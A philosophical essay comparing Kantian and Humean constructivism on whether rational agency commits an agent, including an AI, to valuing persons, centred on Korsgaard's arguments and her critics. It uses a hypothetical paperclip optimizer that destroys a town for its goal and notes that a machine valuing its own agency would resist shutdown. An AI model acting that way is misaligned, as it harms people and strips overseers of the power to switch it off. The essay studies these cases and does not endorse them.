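# Does rational agency commit an AI to valuing persons? Kantian and Humean constructivism compared

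## The question, the two views and the terms they use

Constructivism in ethics is the view that truths about what there is reason to do depend on the standpoint of agents who value and choose, not on facts independent of every such standpoint. Its two main forms, named after Immanuel Kant and David Hume, disagree about whether being a rational agent is enough by itself to commit someone to valuing other people. Kantians think it is, and Humeans disagree. Philosophers in this dispute have mostly had human beings in mind, but the Kantian claim is about all rational agents, so it also covers any AI system that is a rational agent in the relevant sense.

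An artificial optimizer is a system that selects actions by how far they advance a fixed goal, whether or not it judges the goal worth pursuing. Suppose one has the goal of making paperclips and has two options. It can destroy a town and use the land and metal to make 1,000,000 paperclips, or it can spare the town and make 900,000. These forecasts are accurate and account for everything that affects output, including resistance from the townspeople and later reprisals. The system destroys the town because doing so produces more paperclips.

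Has the system made a mistake of reason? Nearly everyone would call the outcome terrible and think the townspeople entitled to prevent it, but neither judgment answers the question. The system would clearly have made a mistake if its forecasts had been wrong and destroying the town had yielded only 800,000 paperclips, because a false belief would have led it to the worse plan by its own measure. It would also have made one if it had foreseen both totals correctly and chosen the smaller, because it would have worked against its own goal. It did neither in the original case, so the remaining question is whether it could have made any other mistake of reason.

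### Realism and constructivism

A realist about value would answer that the townspeople's lives matter, and that this is a fact whatever any agent wants or thinks. On this view, an optimizer that treats the town as scrap metal has overlooked a fact about the world.

In *The Sources of Normativity*, Christine Korsgaard (1992) calls this position substantive realism and contrasts it with a weaker one, procedural realism. Procedural realists hold only that practical questions have right and wrong answers. The opposite view is a kind of nihilism, on which there is nothing anyone ought to do or has reason to do. Even someone who thinks the right answer to "How should I live?" is "Just as you like" is a procedural realist, since on that view people who denied themselves out of a deluded sense of duty would be getting something wrong. Substantive realists also hold that there are correct ways of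 answering moral questions because there are independent moral truths for those ways to track. For constructivists, an answer is correct because correct reasoning leads to it, and there is no independent truth for the reasoning to track.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) defines constructivism as the view that the facts that fix normative truths (truths about what one ought or has reason to do) depend on what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions. Agreement matters more to some constructivists than to others, but they share the idea that normative truths follow from the practical standpoint, the point of view of a being that takes some things to be worth doing or to count as reasons.

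Korsgaard's best illustration is the belief, which most people hold, that if an action is a means to your end, you have a reason to do it. Hardly anyone thinks that this belief requires adding a special kind of entity to the scientific picture of the world. As she reconstructs Kant, he explains the reason by what it is to will an end. Someone who wills an end, and does not merely wish for it, sets herself to bring it about, and to do that is to set herself to take the available means. So a person who wills the end but refuses the means is at odds with her own will, and the principle she violates, which Kant calls the hypothetical imperative, comes from the nature of willing. Kant thought that moral principles could be derived in a similar way. The example doesn't show that he was right, and Humeans can accept all of it, but it makes the constructivist order of explanation intelligible.

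She objects that substantive realism leaves what she calls the normative question unanswered. Someone whom morality requires to face death rather than do a certain act may ask whether this claim on her is really justified. The realist can reply that it is true that she must, and explain again why morality requires it, but she was asking why she should care about such requirements at all. A realist may answer that justification has to stop somewhere. H. A. Prichard, an early twentieth-century intuitionist, thought it was confused to ask for a reason to do one's duty beyond its being one's duty. Still, the objection explains why constructivists want to answer the person who asks "why must I?" by pointing to something she is already doing. For the optimizer, that would mean finding the mistake in its own pursuit of paperclips, without appealing to a fact about the town that this pursuit gives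 it no reason to recognize.

John Rawls introduced the word "constructivism" into moral theory in his Dewey Lectures, *Kantian Constructivism in Moral Theory* (1980), where he explained what he called a Kantian variant of the idea. His subject was justice in a democracy whose citizens disagree about morals, and where each side's claim to possess the moral truth leads only to stalemate. He replaced the search for that truth with a procedure, the original position, in which parties who represent citizens solely as free and equal moral persons choose principles under fair conditions. Apart from the procedure, he wrote, "there are no moral facts". He preferred to call the resulting principles "most reasonable for us" rather than true, and commentators disagree about how much metaphysics to read into this. In *Rawls on Kantian Constructivism*, Jezzi (2016) argues that the lectures do involve a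 theory of moral truth, on which the procedure determines the moral facts, but grants that Rawls was explaining the view rather than defending it. The words "for us" matter more in the case of a paperclip optimizer, because they refer to people who already see themselves as free and equal members of a democratic society, and the optimizer need not see itself this way. Later constructivists who want their arguments to apply to every agent have had to start from something more basic, the bare activity of valuing or choosing.

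### The Kantian and Humean forms

Kantian constructivists hold that some substantive reasons, including moral ones, follow from the standpoint of any rational agent. Korsgaard argues that an agent that values anything is thereby committed to valuing rational nature, both its own and that of others.

Humean constructivists hold that an agent's substantive reasons follow only from the particular values it happens to have and the non-normative facts. Sharon Street, the most prominent of them, accepts that an agent would have reason to make others suffer if it valued their suffering above all and its values contained no inconsistency or factual error.

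"Substantive" here means concerning what to pursue rather than how to pursue it consistently. According to Walden's *Practical Reason Not as Such* (2018), Korsgaard and Street disagree about what practical reasoning as such commits an agent to. Korsgaard thinks it yields specific duties and prohibitions. Street thinks it yields none, so the content of an agent's reasons depends on its "particular, contingently given, evaluative starting points". If the optimizer does value paperclips and values nothing else, then on Street's view it has no reason to spare the town and makes no mistake in destroying it. Street's view doesn't endorse the destruction, and the townspeople, whose starting points are different, have every reason to stop it. On Korsgaard's view, valuing paperclips already commits the optimizer to something that rules out destroying the town.

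An instrumental reason is a reason to take a means to something the agent wants or values, and the agent loses it when it stops wanting or valuing that thing. The optimizer has an instrumental reason to acquire steel wire, and it would lose that reason if its goal changed to counting grains of sand. A categorical reason applies to an agent regardless of what it wants or values. If there are only instrumental reasons, the optimizer has most reason to destroy the town for the extra 100,000 paperclips, because nothing else it pursues is at stake in the example as stipulated. Anyone who thinks the optimizer errs therefore needs a categorical reason. Realists and Kantian constructivists both claim to have one, but they disagree about its source.

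The Kantian source is rational nature, the capacity to set ends and act for reasons. Kant and Korsgaard also call it humanity, which is misleading here because nonhumans could have it too. A person, as the term is used here, is any being with this capacity, whatever its species or legal status. Kantians hold that one must treat persons as ends and never merely as means. For example, one may hire a welder, but one may not melt down his house for the metal while he is inside. An artificial system with rational nature would also be a person, and others would have to treat it as one. So anyone who wants to apply the Kantian argument to the optimizer must accept that the optimizer would be owed this treatment too.

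### Intelligence and final goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake, and by intelligence he means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". On this definition the thesis is hard to resist, because a search for the best plan can serve any goal. If the goal is to make paperclips, a system that gets better at the search gets better at making paperclips. Many people suspect that a sufficiently intelligent machine would recognise that making paperclips does not justify destroying a town, but on Bostrom's view its intelligence does not guarantee this.

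The thesis concerns what is possible, and Bostrom does not claim that engineers could easily give a superintelligent system whatever goal they liked. The thesis also needs exceptions. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong says that it is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence (a system that wants to become much less efficient will not stay intelligent for long) and others are too complex for any agent to store or consult. He defends a narrower version that excludes such goals but still covers making paperclips.

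The thesis also doesn't imply that agents with different final goals will pursue different things from day to day. Bostrom argues that intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals would have instrumental reasons to preserve themselves and to keep those goals unchanged. Even if nearly every agent gains by cooperating with others, this may not provide a basis for morality, because a reason that nearly every agent has can still be conditional on its goals. Armstrong points out that a system skilled in cooperation would stop cooperating once it no longer served the system's purpose. In the town example, cooperating already means 100,000 fewer paperclips, and a categorical reason would have to hold despite that loss.

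Bostrom deliberately framed the thesis in terms of intelligence rather than rationality. Some philosophers use "rational" in a more demanding sense. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, since the man might still plan superbly around his preference, and intelligence as Bostrom defines it requires only that kind of skill.

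He then applies the same reasoning to morality. Even if there are objective moral facts that every fully rational agent would grasp, and grasping them would necessarily motivate the agent to comply, the orthogonality thesis could still be true. A system might have flawless instrumental rationality but lack some other faculty needed for full rationality or for a full understanding of those facts. For example, it might forecast the two paperclip totals without error but be unable to appreciate why the town matters.

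Bostrom's caveat is about moral facts, but it also applies to the Kantian argument, so that argument and the orthogonality thesis do not contradict each other. Korsgaard's conclusion is about what rational agents are committed to, while Bostrom's is about which goals a capable system can pursue. The two would conflict only if skill at means-ends reasoning always brought with it whatever makes something a rational agent in Korsgaard's sense, and if an agent's commitments also controlled its goals. If the optimizer lacks the extra faculty, a realist can still maintain that there is a truth about the town that it fails to see. A Kantian constructivist, however, may have to concede that the system is not a rational agent and so, like a landslide, has made no mistake.

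### Four claims

To show that the optimizer errs in destroying the town, a Kantian needs four claims.

Claim 1: The system is a valuer. It takes some things to be worth doing, and does not merely tend to bring them about.

Claim 2: A valuer must, on pain of incoherence, value its own rational nature.

Claim 3: A valuer that must value its own rational nature must also value the rational nature of others.

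Claim 4 is that the resulting norm has authority over the system, so the system has reason to comply and makes a mistake if it does not.

A critic can accept some of these and reject the rest, with quite different results for the town. Whether the system is a valuer depends heavily on what valuing involves. Armstrong uses an informal test on which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. The optimizer passes this test, and arguably a thermostat does too. Street asks for more. In the account Walden quotes, valuing often involves experiencing particular facts as calling for particular responses. For example, you might experience the fact that a friend lent you her car two months ago as a reason to do her a favor today. We can't tell from a count of finished paperclips whether anything like this goes on in the system that made them.

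If the system is a valuer but need not value its own rational nature, it may be committed to valuing only paperclips, as a Humean would expect. If it must value its own rational nature but need not value anyone else's, it would have a reason to protect its own capacity to set ends, but the townspeople would be no safer than before.

Korsgaard follows the eighteenth-century moralist Joseph Butler in distinguishing authority from power. If my obligation to obey a ruler came only from his ability to punish me, a crime I got away with would not be a crime. If the authority of my reasons came from the strength of my desires, I would always do what I had reason to do. An agent can therefore break a norm that has authority over it, and the norm still applies when broken.

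All four claims leave open what the system would do, because a rational commitment is something an agent must accept on pain of incoherence, whether or not it does accept it or act on it. Even if all four claims were true, the optimizer could still destroy the town to make 1,000,000 paperclips, though this would be a mistake of reason. It could also spare the town without being committed to anything, because its designers had blocked every plan that involves demolition. Armstrong reports that people surprisingly often believe that any sufficiently intelligent being would behave morally. That belief is a prediction about conduct, and the four claims support it only with a further premise about how incoherence in a system's commitments would change the actions it selects.

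## Korsgaard's argument that valuing anything requires valuing one's own rational nature

Korsgaard gives two arguments for claim 2, that a valuer must, on pain of incoherence, value its own rational nature. The first is in her 1986 paper "Kant's Formula of Humanity", and the second is in *The Sources of Normativity*, which she gave as lectures in 1992 and published as a book in 1996. Both draw on an idea she finds in Kant, that if things matter because they matter to us, then we must take ourselves to matter. Neither argument shows that a valuer must value other people, which requires a further step.

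For example, Ana plays bass in a band that has a concert on Friday. On Tuesday evening she feels like watching television, but she practises for two hours instead because she wants to play well.

### The 1986 argument

Korsgaard tries to derive Kant's Formula of Humanity, the command to treat people as ends and never merely as means, from what people take for granted when they pursue any end at all. Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, summarises her old argument, which one can set out in six steps:

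1. An agent who rationally chooses an end takes that end to be good.
2. Most of our ends are things we happen to be inclined toward, and such things are not good in themselves.
3. So the agent must suppose that her own rational choice makes them good.
4. Her capacity for rational choice, which is her rational nature, is therefore the condition of the goodness of her ends, and it has no further condition.
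5. Whatever is the unconditioned condition of all value must itself be valued.
6. So the agent must value her rational nature as an end in itself.

A condition of a thing's value is whatever has to hold for the thing to be valuable. By choosing to practise, Ana shows that she takes playing well on Friday to be good. She doesn't think a clean bass line would be worth having in a world where nobody cared for music, so its goodness must depend on something. Her wanting it is not enough, since she also wants to watch television, and smokers want cigarettes that they think they would be better off without. The concert differs because she has considered her desire to play well and chosen to act on it. If the concert's value has no condition beyond that choice, she is treating her own power of choosing as what makes it worth an evening's work.

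Philosophers call this a regress argument because it goes back from a valued thing to the condition of its value, then to the condition of that, until it reaches something that needs no condition. It is doubtful whether Kant argued this way. Timmermann (2006), in *Value without regress*, holds that the relevant passage of Kant's *Groundwork* contains no such regress and only surveys candidates for an objective end. He also denies that Kant thought people special because they confer value on what they choose. If Timmermann is right, Korsgaard cannot cite Kant in support of the argument, but the truth of its premises does not depend on Kant.

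### The argument from practical identity

In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard starts from reflection. An animal, she says, attends to the world and acts on its desires. A human being can also attend to the desires themselves. Someone who notices that she feels like watching television can ask whether this is a reason to do it, and she has to answer somehow before she can act.

Korsgaard thinks people answer such questions by consulting a practical identity, a description under which they value themselves and find their lives worth living. Most people have several. Someone may be a mother, a citizen and a Quaker, and each identity gives her reasons and rules out certain acts. We can say that a psychiatrist doesn't repeat what her patients tell her, without using the word "ought", because the requirement is already part of the role. According to Korsgaard, obligation arises because a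 person who violates an identity that is fundamental to her can no longer think of herself under the description that made her life seem worth living.

So far any identity would do, including an egoist's. The rest of the argument tries to find one that nobody can do without:

1. A reflective agent cannot act on an impulse unless she takes it to be a reason.
2. She can take it to be a reason only in the light of some practical identity.
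3. Her particular identities are contingent. She could give up any of them, and she can ask why she should live up to it.
4. It is not contingent that she needs some identity or other, because without one she would have no reasons and could not act. Her particular identities therefore bind her partly because she is a being that needs them.
5. This need can give her a reason only if she values herself as a being that has it, which is to value her rational nature.
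6. So she must value her rational nature if she is to act for reasons at all.

Ana's reason to practise comes from thinking of herself as a member of the band. She might have taken up chess instead, and she may leave the band one day, so she can ask why being a bass player should give her any reason to act. Part of the answer is that if she had no such roles, she would have no reason to do one thing rather than another. Korsgaard argues that she cares about this only because she already values herself as someone who acts for reasons.

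Erkan (2025), in *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value*, points out that Korsgaard is describing the logical form of purposeful action, and that people can act autonomously without consciously ascribing absolute value to themselves. Korsgaard claims that they would have to accept that they have this value if they followed their own reasoning through.

### Wanting an end and thinking it good

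A critic can reject the first step of either argument by denying that Ana must think anything good. On the critic's account, she practised because she wanted to play well more than she wanted to watch television. Korsgaard replies that a choice may look like this to an observer but can't look like this to the person making it. Ana can't just wait for the stronger desire to move her. She has to decide, and to decide she must take something to count in favor of one option. On Korsgaard's view, even someone who acts on every passing desire treats "I feel like it" as a reason.

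This seems right about people who deliberate, though it limits the argument to them. In "Valuing Our Humanity" Korsgaard gives the example of an antelope that a lion is about to attack. The antelope knows to run, but doesn't know that it has a reason to. The first step of the argument would not apply to any system that likewise pursues its goal without knowing that it has a reason to, and the paperclip optimizer may be such a system.

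The argument also depends on how much "good" means. Ridge (2005), in *Why Must We Treat Humanity with Respect?*, thinks the premise should be fairly uncontroversial as long as "good" means little more than "choiceworthy". Korsgaard sometimes means more than that. In her recent work she writes that when we pursue what is good for us, we treat it as good absolutely. Ana might object to this, since she can think the concert worth her own evening without thinking that it matters from any point of view but hers. With the weaker meaning, Korsgaard can conclude at most that Ana must treat herself as a source of reasons for herself. That could be enough for claim 2, but it makes claim 3 harder to reach, because it doesn't yet give Ana's standing any weight with others, or theirs any weight with her.

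### What makes an end good

In the 1986 argument, Korsgaard moves from "this end is not good in itself" to "my choice makes it good". A realist will object that perhaps Ana should practise because music is worth playing well, and her choice is a response to that fact. John Skorupski, one of the critics discussed in Stern's *The Value of Humanity* (2011), asks why there couldn't be valuable things to do even if humanity were worthless.

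Korsgaard has several arguments against realism besides the complaint that it leaves the normative question unanswered. She thinks realists end the regress of justification simply by declaring that some things are intrinsically normative. She also thinks we would be unfree if we acted on reasons that came from outside us. Realists have replied to these arguments, and Stern doesn't try to settle the dispute. He grants her the rejection of realism to see whether the rest of the argument works, but he is clear that a great deal depends on that rejection.

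A reader who rejects realism may still not accept the next step, because there are other ways to be an anti-realist. Ridge treats the step as an inference to the best explanation: we rightly judge our ends good, and our having chosen them explains their goodness better than realism can. He objects that Korsgaard has left out quasi-realism, a view he takes from Simon Blackburn. Quasi-realists hold that moral statements mainly express attitudes and do not describe moral facts, but that people are still entitled to talk much as realists do. If Ana says that playing well would be worthwhile even if she hadn't chosen it, a quasi-realist can take her to be expressing approval of playing well, whether or not anyone chooses it. She can then deny that her choice makes the end good without believing in mysterious facts. Korsgaard would need a separate argument against this view, and Ridge finds none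 in her work. He even suspects that she holds a version of it herself. She holds that correct procedures settle moral questions, and he asks what makes a procedure correct. Appealing to another procedure would threaten a regress, and appealing to an independent fact would bring back realism.

Ridge's second objection is that the conclusion conflicts with the premises. Korsgaard rejects realism because she holds that nothing is valuable unless it is rationally valued. She then concludes that rational nature is unconditionally valuable, which should mean that it would be valuable even if nobody valued it. Ridge compares this to arguing that because everything must have a cause, there must be a first cause that has none.

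This is a fair objection to the 1986 version, in which Korsgaard was inclined to give humanity something like intrinsic value. She now holds that all value, including our own, comes from the activity of valuing, and that valuing anything else presupposes valuing ourselves. This removes the contradiction, because rational nature is no longer an exception to the rule, but it is less clear how its value is still unconditional. Ridge suggests on her behalf that the condition might always hold, if no rational agent could fail to value its own humanity. Erkan describes a woman whose persistent depression has left her valuing nothing, including herself, and on Korsgaard's account it follows that nothing has value for her. Korsgaard could reply that such a person no longer sees herself as having any reason to act. Korsgaard's argument is addressed only to agents who value something, and she accepts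 that she can't stop a sceptic who is prepared to give up agency altogether.

Korsgaard calls her argument transcendental, meaning that it starts from something undeniable, here that people act for reasons, and asks what must be true for that to be possible. The philosopher Barry Stroud argued in 1968 that such arguments can at best show what we must believe, not how things are. Korsgaard's argument might therefore show that we must value humanity without showing that humanity really is valuable. She answers that value, like color, is accessible only from within a certain standpoint. Looking for the value of humanity from outside the standpoint of choice is a mistake, like opening a skull to look for the red its owner sees. Stern accepts this as a modest version of the argument. Allan Gibbard, who criticizes Korsgaard elsewhere, defends her here, since he holds that asking whether humanity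 is valuable is the same as asking whether to value it.

So the revised argument does not assume the realism that Korsgaard rejects, but it works only if realism is false. The modest conclusion is enough for claim 2, because that claim is only about what a valuer must value.

### Must the source of value be valuable?

Even if choice is the condition of all value, it may not be valuable itself, because a condition of value need not have value. A drug that cures a disease and does nothing else is valuable only if people catch the disease, but that doesn't make the disease valuable.

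A defender of Korsgaard could reply that the disease only provides the occasion for the drug, which is valuable because it helps the patients, whom we do value. On this reply, a source of value has to be valuable, but not every condition of value does. Rae Langton, whom Erkan quotes, doubts that even a source has to be valuable. In her view, whoever makes things good need not be good, just as someone who paints a wall blue need not be blue. She adds that chicken manure can produce good roses and that war can produce good poets.

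Most of Langton's examples involve causes. Manure, for instance, helps a rose grow but has no part in setting the standards by which the rose is good. On Korsgaard's view, by contrast, Ana makes the concert worth pursuing by taking it to be worth pursuing. Andrea Sangiovanni has an objection that doesn't depend on causes. Suppose that valuing something consists in endorsing it on reflection. He argues that it doesn't follow that reflective endorsement, or the capacity for it, is valuable, because those are judgments about what is good, and a theory of what valuing is doesn't supply them.

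I think we can see Sangiovanni's point in Ana's case by supposing that she regards her power of choice with complete indifference.

 Her endorsement would still be what makes practising worthwhile, and nothing in that fact obliges her to admire or cherish the power she used.

Korsgaard no longer relies on the general principle. In "Valuing Our Humanity" she answers the objection by explaining what it means to value a person. Valuing a painting may involve looking at it or preserving it, but we value people chiefly by treating their interests and choices as worth something. If Ana helps her brother move a piano only because he wants it moved, she is valuing him. Likewise, when she practises only because the concert is important to her, she is valuing herself, whether or not she has any warm feelings about her capacity to choose.

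This improves the argument by replacing a doubtful principle about conditions with a plausible account of valuing people. But the account applies only if Ana acts for no reason beyond the fact that the interest is hers, and a realist would say that she practises for the sake of the music. The argument therefore depends as much as before on rejecting realism.

The new argument also leaves open what Ana values in herself. Korsgaard distinguishes between treating humanity as a valuable property and treating it as a normative standing. Someone who prizes her intelligence as a property might do mathematics to stay sharp or avoid drugs that damage the brain. Citizenship is a standing because it gives the citizen powers, such as the right to vote. Korsgaard now thinks our humanity is like citizenship in that it gives us the power to make our ends count. If Ana resolves on Monday to practise every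 evening, she makes a rule for herself that still holds on Tuesday, even if she would rather watch television. She may drop the plan if she decides the concert isn't worth it, but not just because she doesn't feel like practising. By treating the rule as binding, she claims the authority to make it.

That authority belongs to rational nature. But Korsgaard thinks Ana also makes a simpler claim when she acts, that what is good for her is worth pursuing. Many of these goods, such as food and freedom from pain, are good for other animals too, and Korsgaard concludes that animals are also ends in themselves. In making this claim, Ana values herself as a creature with interests, and her rationality matters only because a rational being has to ask whether its interests are worth pursuing. Claim 2 is specifically about rational nature, so it depends on the argument about authority.

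### The Mafioso and the regress of identities

The argument from practical identity faces a further difficulty, because some identities seem to bind people to do terrible things. In his reply to Korsgaard in the 1996 book, G. A. Cohen imagined a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honor. When the code requires something hideous and he feels like backing out, he steels himself, much as other people do when duty is hard. If obligation comes from practical identity, the Mafioso appears to have an obligation to commit the crime.

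Korsgaard accepts that, in a sense, the Mafioso has an obligation to follow his code. She thinks the obligation is real, and not merely a feeling, because he endorses the identity behind it. But she also thinks he has stopped reflecting too soon. She argues that reflection has a constitutive rule, one that a person must follow to count as reflecting at all, which is to continue until one reaches an answer that leaves nothing further to ask. In her view, if the Mafioso asked why his code should govern him, he would eventually arrive at the value of his humanity, and from there at morality. He would then find a deeper obligation to give up his role. This conclusion depends on the step from valuing his own humanity to valuing other people's, since a Mafioso who valued only his own could go on robbing everyone else.

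The rule is supposed to end the regress without the fiat she accuses realists of. She makes a related point in "Valuing Our Humanity" with George, who can't see how "B" follows from "if A then B" and "A". Adding this rule of inference as a premise would not help him, because he would still have to reason in accordance with it to reach "B". Principles of this kind guide thought without serving as premises, so no one needs a further reason to adopt them. If valuing one's own humanity is like this, it is already part of treating anything as a reason, and asking for a reason to do it makes no sense.

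The comparison helps only if every other identity leaves a question open, and Stern doubts this. He imagines a loving son who knows that his identity is contingent, in the sense that he might have grown up without any affection for his mother. Suppose someone suggests that he become a ruthless city trader, stop visiting his ill mother, and spend the time on profitable deals. The son would see no reason to take the suggestion seriously unless he had already stopped caring about her. He has reflected on the question and found nothing that counts against being who he is.

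Stern's example is persuasive, but the same defense that works for the loving son also works for the Mafioso. If a person can reasonably stop at a contingent identity when no consideration he recognizes tells against it, then a Mafioso who recognizes no objection to his code of honor can stop there too. Critics of Korsgaard who find the son's attitude sensible therefore have to find some fault in the Mafioso other than his failure to reflect further, or concede that he may be making no mistake of reason.

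Stern reconstructs the argument without this regress. To choose rationally, you must take your action to be the rational thing to do. Since realism is false, the action can't be rational in itself. Your practical identity must make it rational, which it can do only if you see some value in that identity. But no particular identity can be valuable in itself, because that would be realism again, so its value must lie in giving you a life with reasons in it. You can care about having reasons only if you think it important to lead a rationally structured life, and you can think that important only if you value yourself as a rational agent.

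Stern prefers this version to a simpler one, in which you can't think that your desire makes a piece of cake worth eating unless you regard yourself as valuable. Satan could use the simpler version to conclude that his devilish nature is valuable, whereas Stern's version commits Satan only to valuing his rational nature. Stern avoids Korsgaard's talk of needs for the same reason. An agent who thinks her needs are important must value herself, but she could value herself as a rational agent, as a devil or simply as the particular individual she is.

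Two steps remain doubtful. One is the claim that an identity has value only for what it contributes. Rejecting realism rules out the idea that being a father is valuable whatever anyone thinks, but a father who rejects realism can still say that it is valuable to him because he values it, and that no further justification is needed. A Humean constructivist would be inclined to say this, and Stern's argument gives the Humean no reason to withdraw it.

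The other is the claim that whoever thinks it important to have reasons must value being a rational agent. Gibbard asks why he couldn't regard reflective choice as a burden, relieved only by handling it in some admirable way. As in the earlier example of the cure, a patient values her medicine because she is ill, but she would rather not be ill. Similarly, someone might value having reasons because she can't act without them, yet wish she were an animal that could, such as a cat. Stern replies for Korsgaard that unless this person valued her humanity, it could not give her any reason to adopt an identity, and she would have no reasons at all. But the patient has reason to take her medicine without valuing the illness, because she values herself. The reluctant chooser may likewise value herself, though not for her capacity to choose.

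### The 2025 reconstruction and the premises still in dispute

Erkan tries to repair the argument in response to Langton, Sangiovanni and Paul Guyer. Guyer agrees that rational choice might halt the regress, but he thinks that a capacity to create value can't explain why anyone should respect that capacity. He thinks the argument has to begin with something valuable in itself, which he takes to be freedom. Erkan wants to avoid starting from a value that exists independently of valuing, and borrows Langton's suggestion that value might be both conferred and intrinsic. If I value myself as an end, I both confer the value and receive it, so it depends on nothing outside me.

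He then adds an account of how choices connect over time. When Ana treats the coming concert as a reason to practise, she commits herself to treating similar concerts as reasons in similar circumstances. Each time she does so, she reaffirms her identity as a musician. By relying on that identity, she treats herself as an authority on what she has reason to do. In Erkan's view, this means she recognizes that her humanity has a certain inherent status.

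This explains better than the original how a single choice could involve a standing commitment, but it is a weaker reply to the critics. Erkan describes the status as an original right to self-rule, derived from nothing else, and says that an action is fully authoritative only if the abilities that govern it have this kind of authority. A critic who doubts that the power to confer value must itself be valuable will ask why anyone should grant that power original authority. Erkan could answer that agents treat themselves as having such authority, which repeats Korsgaard's own restatement, or that they really do have it, which comes close to Guyer's view that something is valuable from the start.

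Philosophers disagree about whether the argument as a whole succeeds. Ridge concludes that the regress argument fails. Stern thought in 2011 that his reconstruction worked on its own terms, but he later became more critical. In *Valuing humanity*, Stern and Watts (2019) draw on Kierkegaard to argue that Korsgaard goes too far in attributing absolute value to humanity, and that her argument can't work without that claim. She might need so strong a claim because of the regress. If humanity had only the ordinary kind of value that a concert has, Ana could ask what made it valuable, and the search for conditions would start again.

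The premise that a deliberating agent must see something good in what it chooses has withstood criticism best, at least when "good" means only "worth choosing". Philosophers still disagree about whether choice makes ends good, because that depends on the wider dispute over realism and on whether Korsgaard has considered every alternative to it. They also disagree about whether an agent who confers value must value its own rational nature. Korsgaard's restatement makes it plausible that someone who pursues her interests simply because they are hers values herself. It is harder to show that she must value herself as a rational being, and not just as a creature with interests or as the particular person she is.

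## From valuing oneself to valuing other persons

Korsgaard admits that her argument so far shows at most that an agent must value its own humanity. It doesn't show that the agent has obligations to anyone else. To show that, she needs claim 3, that a valuer required to value its own rational nature must also value the rational nature of others.

The townspeople's safety depends on this claim. An optimizer that valued only its own agency would have no reason to spare them. They might even be worse off than if claim 2 were false, because the surest way to stop the machine is to switch it off, and a machine that valued its own agency would always have some reason to resist. A system that cared only about paperclips would have a reason to resist only when a shutdown would mean fewer paperclips.

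### Why consistency is not enough

Consistency alone doesn't take us to claim 3, and in *The Sources of Normativity* Korsgaard rejects the argument that it does. According to that argument, if my humanity makes my ends worth pursuing, then yours makes your ends worth pursuing too. Suppose Ana's neighbour Tom has an exam on Wednesday morning, and her practising on Tuesday night keeps him awake. Consistency requires Ana to grant that Tom's need for sleep gives him a reason to want quiet, just as the concert gives her a reason to practise, but it doesn't require her to treat his need as a reason for her to stop.

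Someone who thinks about everyone in this way is an egoist in a sense that Korsgaard takes from Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism*. She need not be selfish and may be devoted to her family. But she thinks that other people's reasons have no claim on her unless she has some special reason, such as a friendship or a contract, to take them into account. *The Myth of Egoism* (Korsgaard, 2000) describes a different principle, which tells a rational agent to maximize the satisfaction of his own desires. An egoist of Nagel's kind can consistently accept claim 2 for every agent. She agrees that Tom has reason to value his rational nature and denies only that she has reason to value Tom's.

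In Korsgaard's terms, the egoist thinks reasons are private, so that each has force only for the agent whose reason it is. A public reason also has force for others. *Social Relations and Constructivist Publicity of Reasons* quotes R. Jay Wallace's definition, on which anything that gives me a reason to act equally gives other people corresponding reasons.

Korsgaard adds that even a successful argument from consistency would produce the wrong kind of obligation. Ana would owe it to herself to stop playing, because otherwise her thinking would be inconsistent. But if playing on wrongs anyone, it wrongs Tom, so she would owe it to him to stop.

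### The private-language analogy

Korsgaard instead denies that reasons were ever private, so there is no gap between my reasons and yours to cross. She models her argument on one of Ludwig Wittgenstein's, in which someone gives the name "S" to a sensation that nobody else could identify. On Korsgaard's reading, saying that a word has a meaning is saying that one ought to use it in a certain way, so it must be possible to misuse it. But if "S" refers to whatever makes this person feel like saying "S", the person can never misuse it, so it has no meaning.

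Korsgaard therefore concludes that meaning requires two parties, one who lays down the rule for a word and one who can follow or break it. She thinks that reasons have the same structure. To call something a reason for an action is to say that one should do the action because of it, and this again requires a lawgiver and someone who could disobey. When Ana decides to practise, both parties are within her. Her thinking self makes the decision, and her acting self could disobey it by turning on the television.

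This analogy supports less than Korsgaard needs. As she says herself, Wittgenstein's argument allows a person to invent a language of her own. It excludes only a language that she could not, even in principle, teach to anyone else. The parallel conclusion is that any reason a person has must be one that others could in principle understand, and an egoist can accept that. Tom understands why Ana is practising. He could explain it to another neighbour, and he might even notice that she is working on the wrong song. But none of this gives him a reason to help her play well, or gives her a reason to let him sleep.

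Two people can share a reason in a weaker or a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, both recognize that it counts in favour of what one of them is doing. In the stronger sense, it counts for both of them when each decides what to do. The comparison with language supports sharing only in the weaker sense, but Ana has an obligation to Tom only if she must share his reason in the stronger sense. Korsgaard writes that to act on a reason is to act on a consideration whose force "may be shared with others", but this doesn't settle whether Ana must share Tom's reason, because an egoist who sometimes takes up her friends' reasons can agree that their force may be shared.

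In a 2018 article examining both steps of Korsgaard's case, De Maagt reports widespread agreement that the argument from publicity fails to show that we must value everyone's humanity. Its critics include John Skorupski, Joshua Gert and Wallace. Michael Cholbi replied in 1999 to her treatment of egoism.

### Other people's demands

Korsgaard also appeals to what happens when someone speaks to us. If a stranger calls out Ana's name in the street, she can walk on, but she will now be ignoring him, and will probably want to call back that she is late. Korsgaard concludes that the stranger has given Ana a reason to stop, even if other reasons outweigh it. We find it almost impossible to hear words in a language we know as mere noise, so other people can make us think whether we want to or not. In Korsgaard's view, we seem to need a reason to ignore other people's reasons, but not a reason to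 take them into account.

She expects the egoist to answer that this is only psychology, and that people's tendency to give in to one another doesn't show that they must treat one another's demands as reasons. She responds with an argument borrowed from Nagel. Suppose Tom bangs on the wall and asks Ana how she would like it if someone did to her what she is doing to him. Ana realizes that she would resent it as well as dislike it, and to resent it is to think that the other person has a reason to stop. If she can make that claim on others just because she is someone, then Tom, who is also someone, can make it on her.

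Korsgaard acknowledges that the argument works only if Ana sees herself as one person among others. She thinks Ana can't avoid this, because in hearing Tom's words as words Ana already acknowledges that he is someone. But to understand Tom, Ana only has to recognize that he has thoughts and wishes, not that his wishes have any authority over her. A good con man, for example, understands his victims very well without giving their wishes any such authority.

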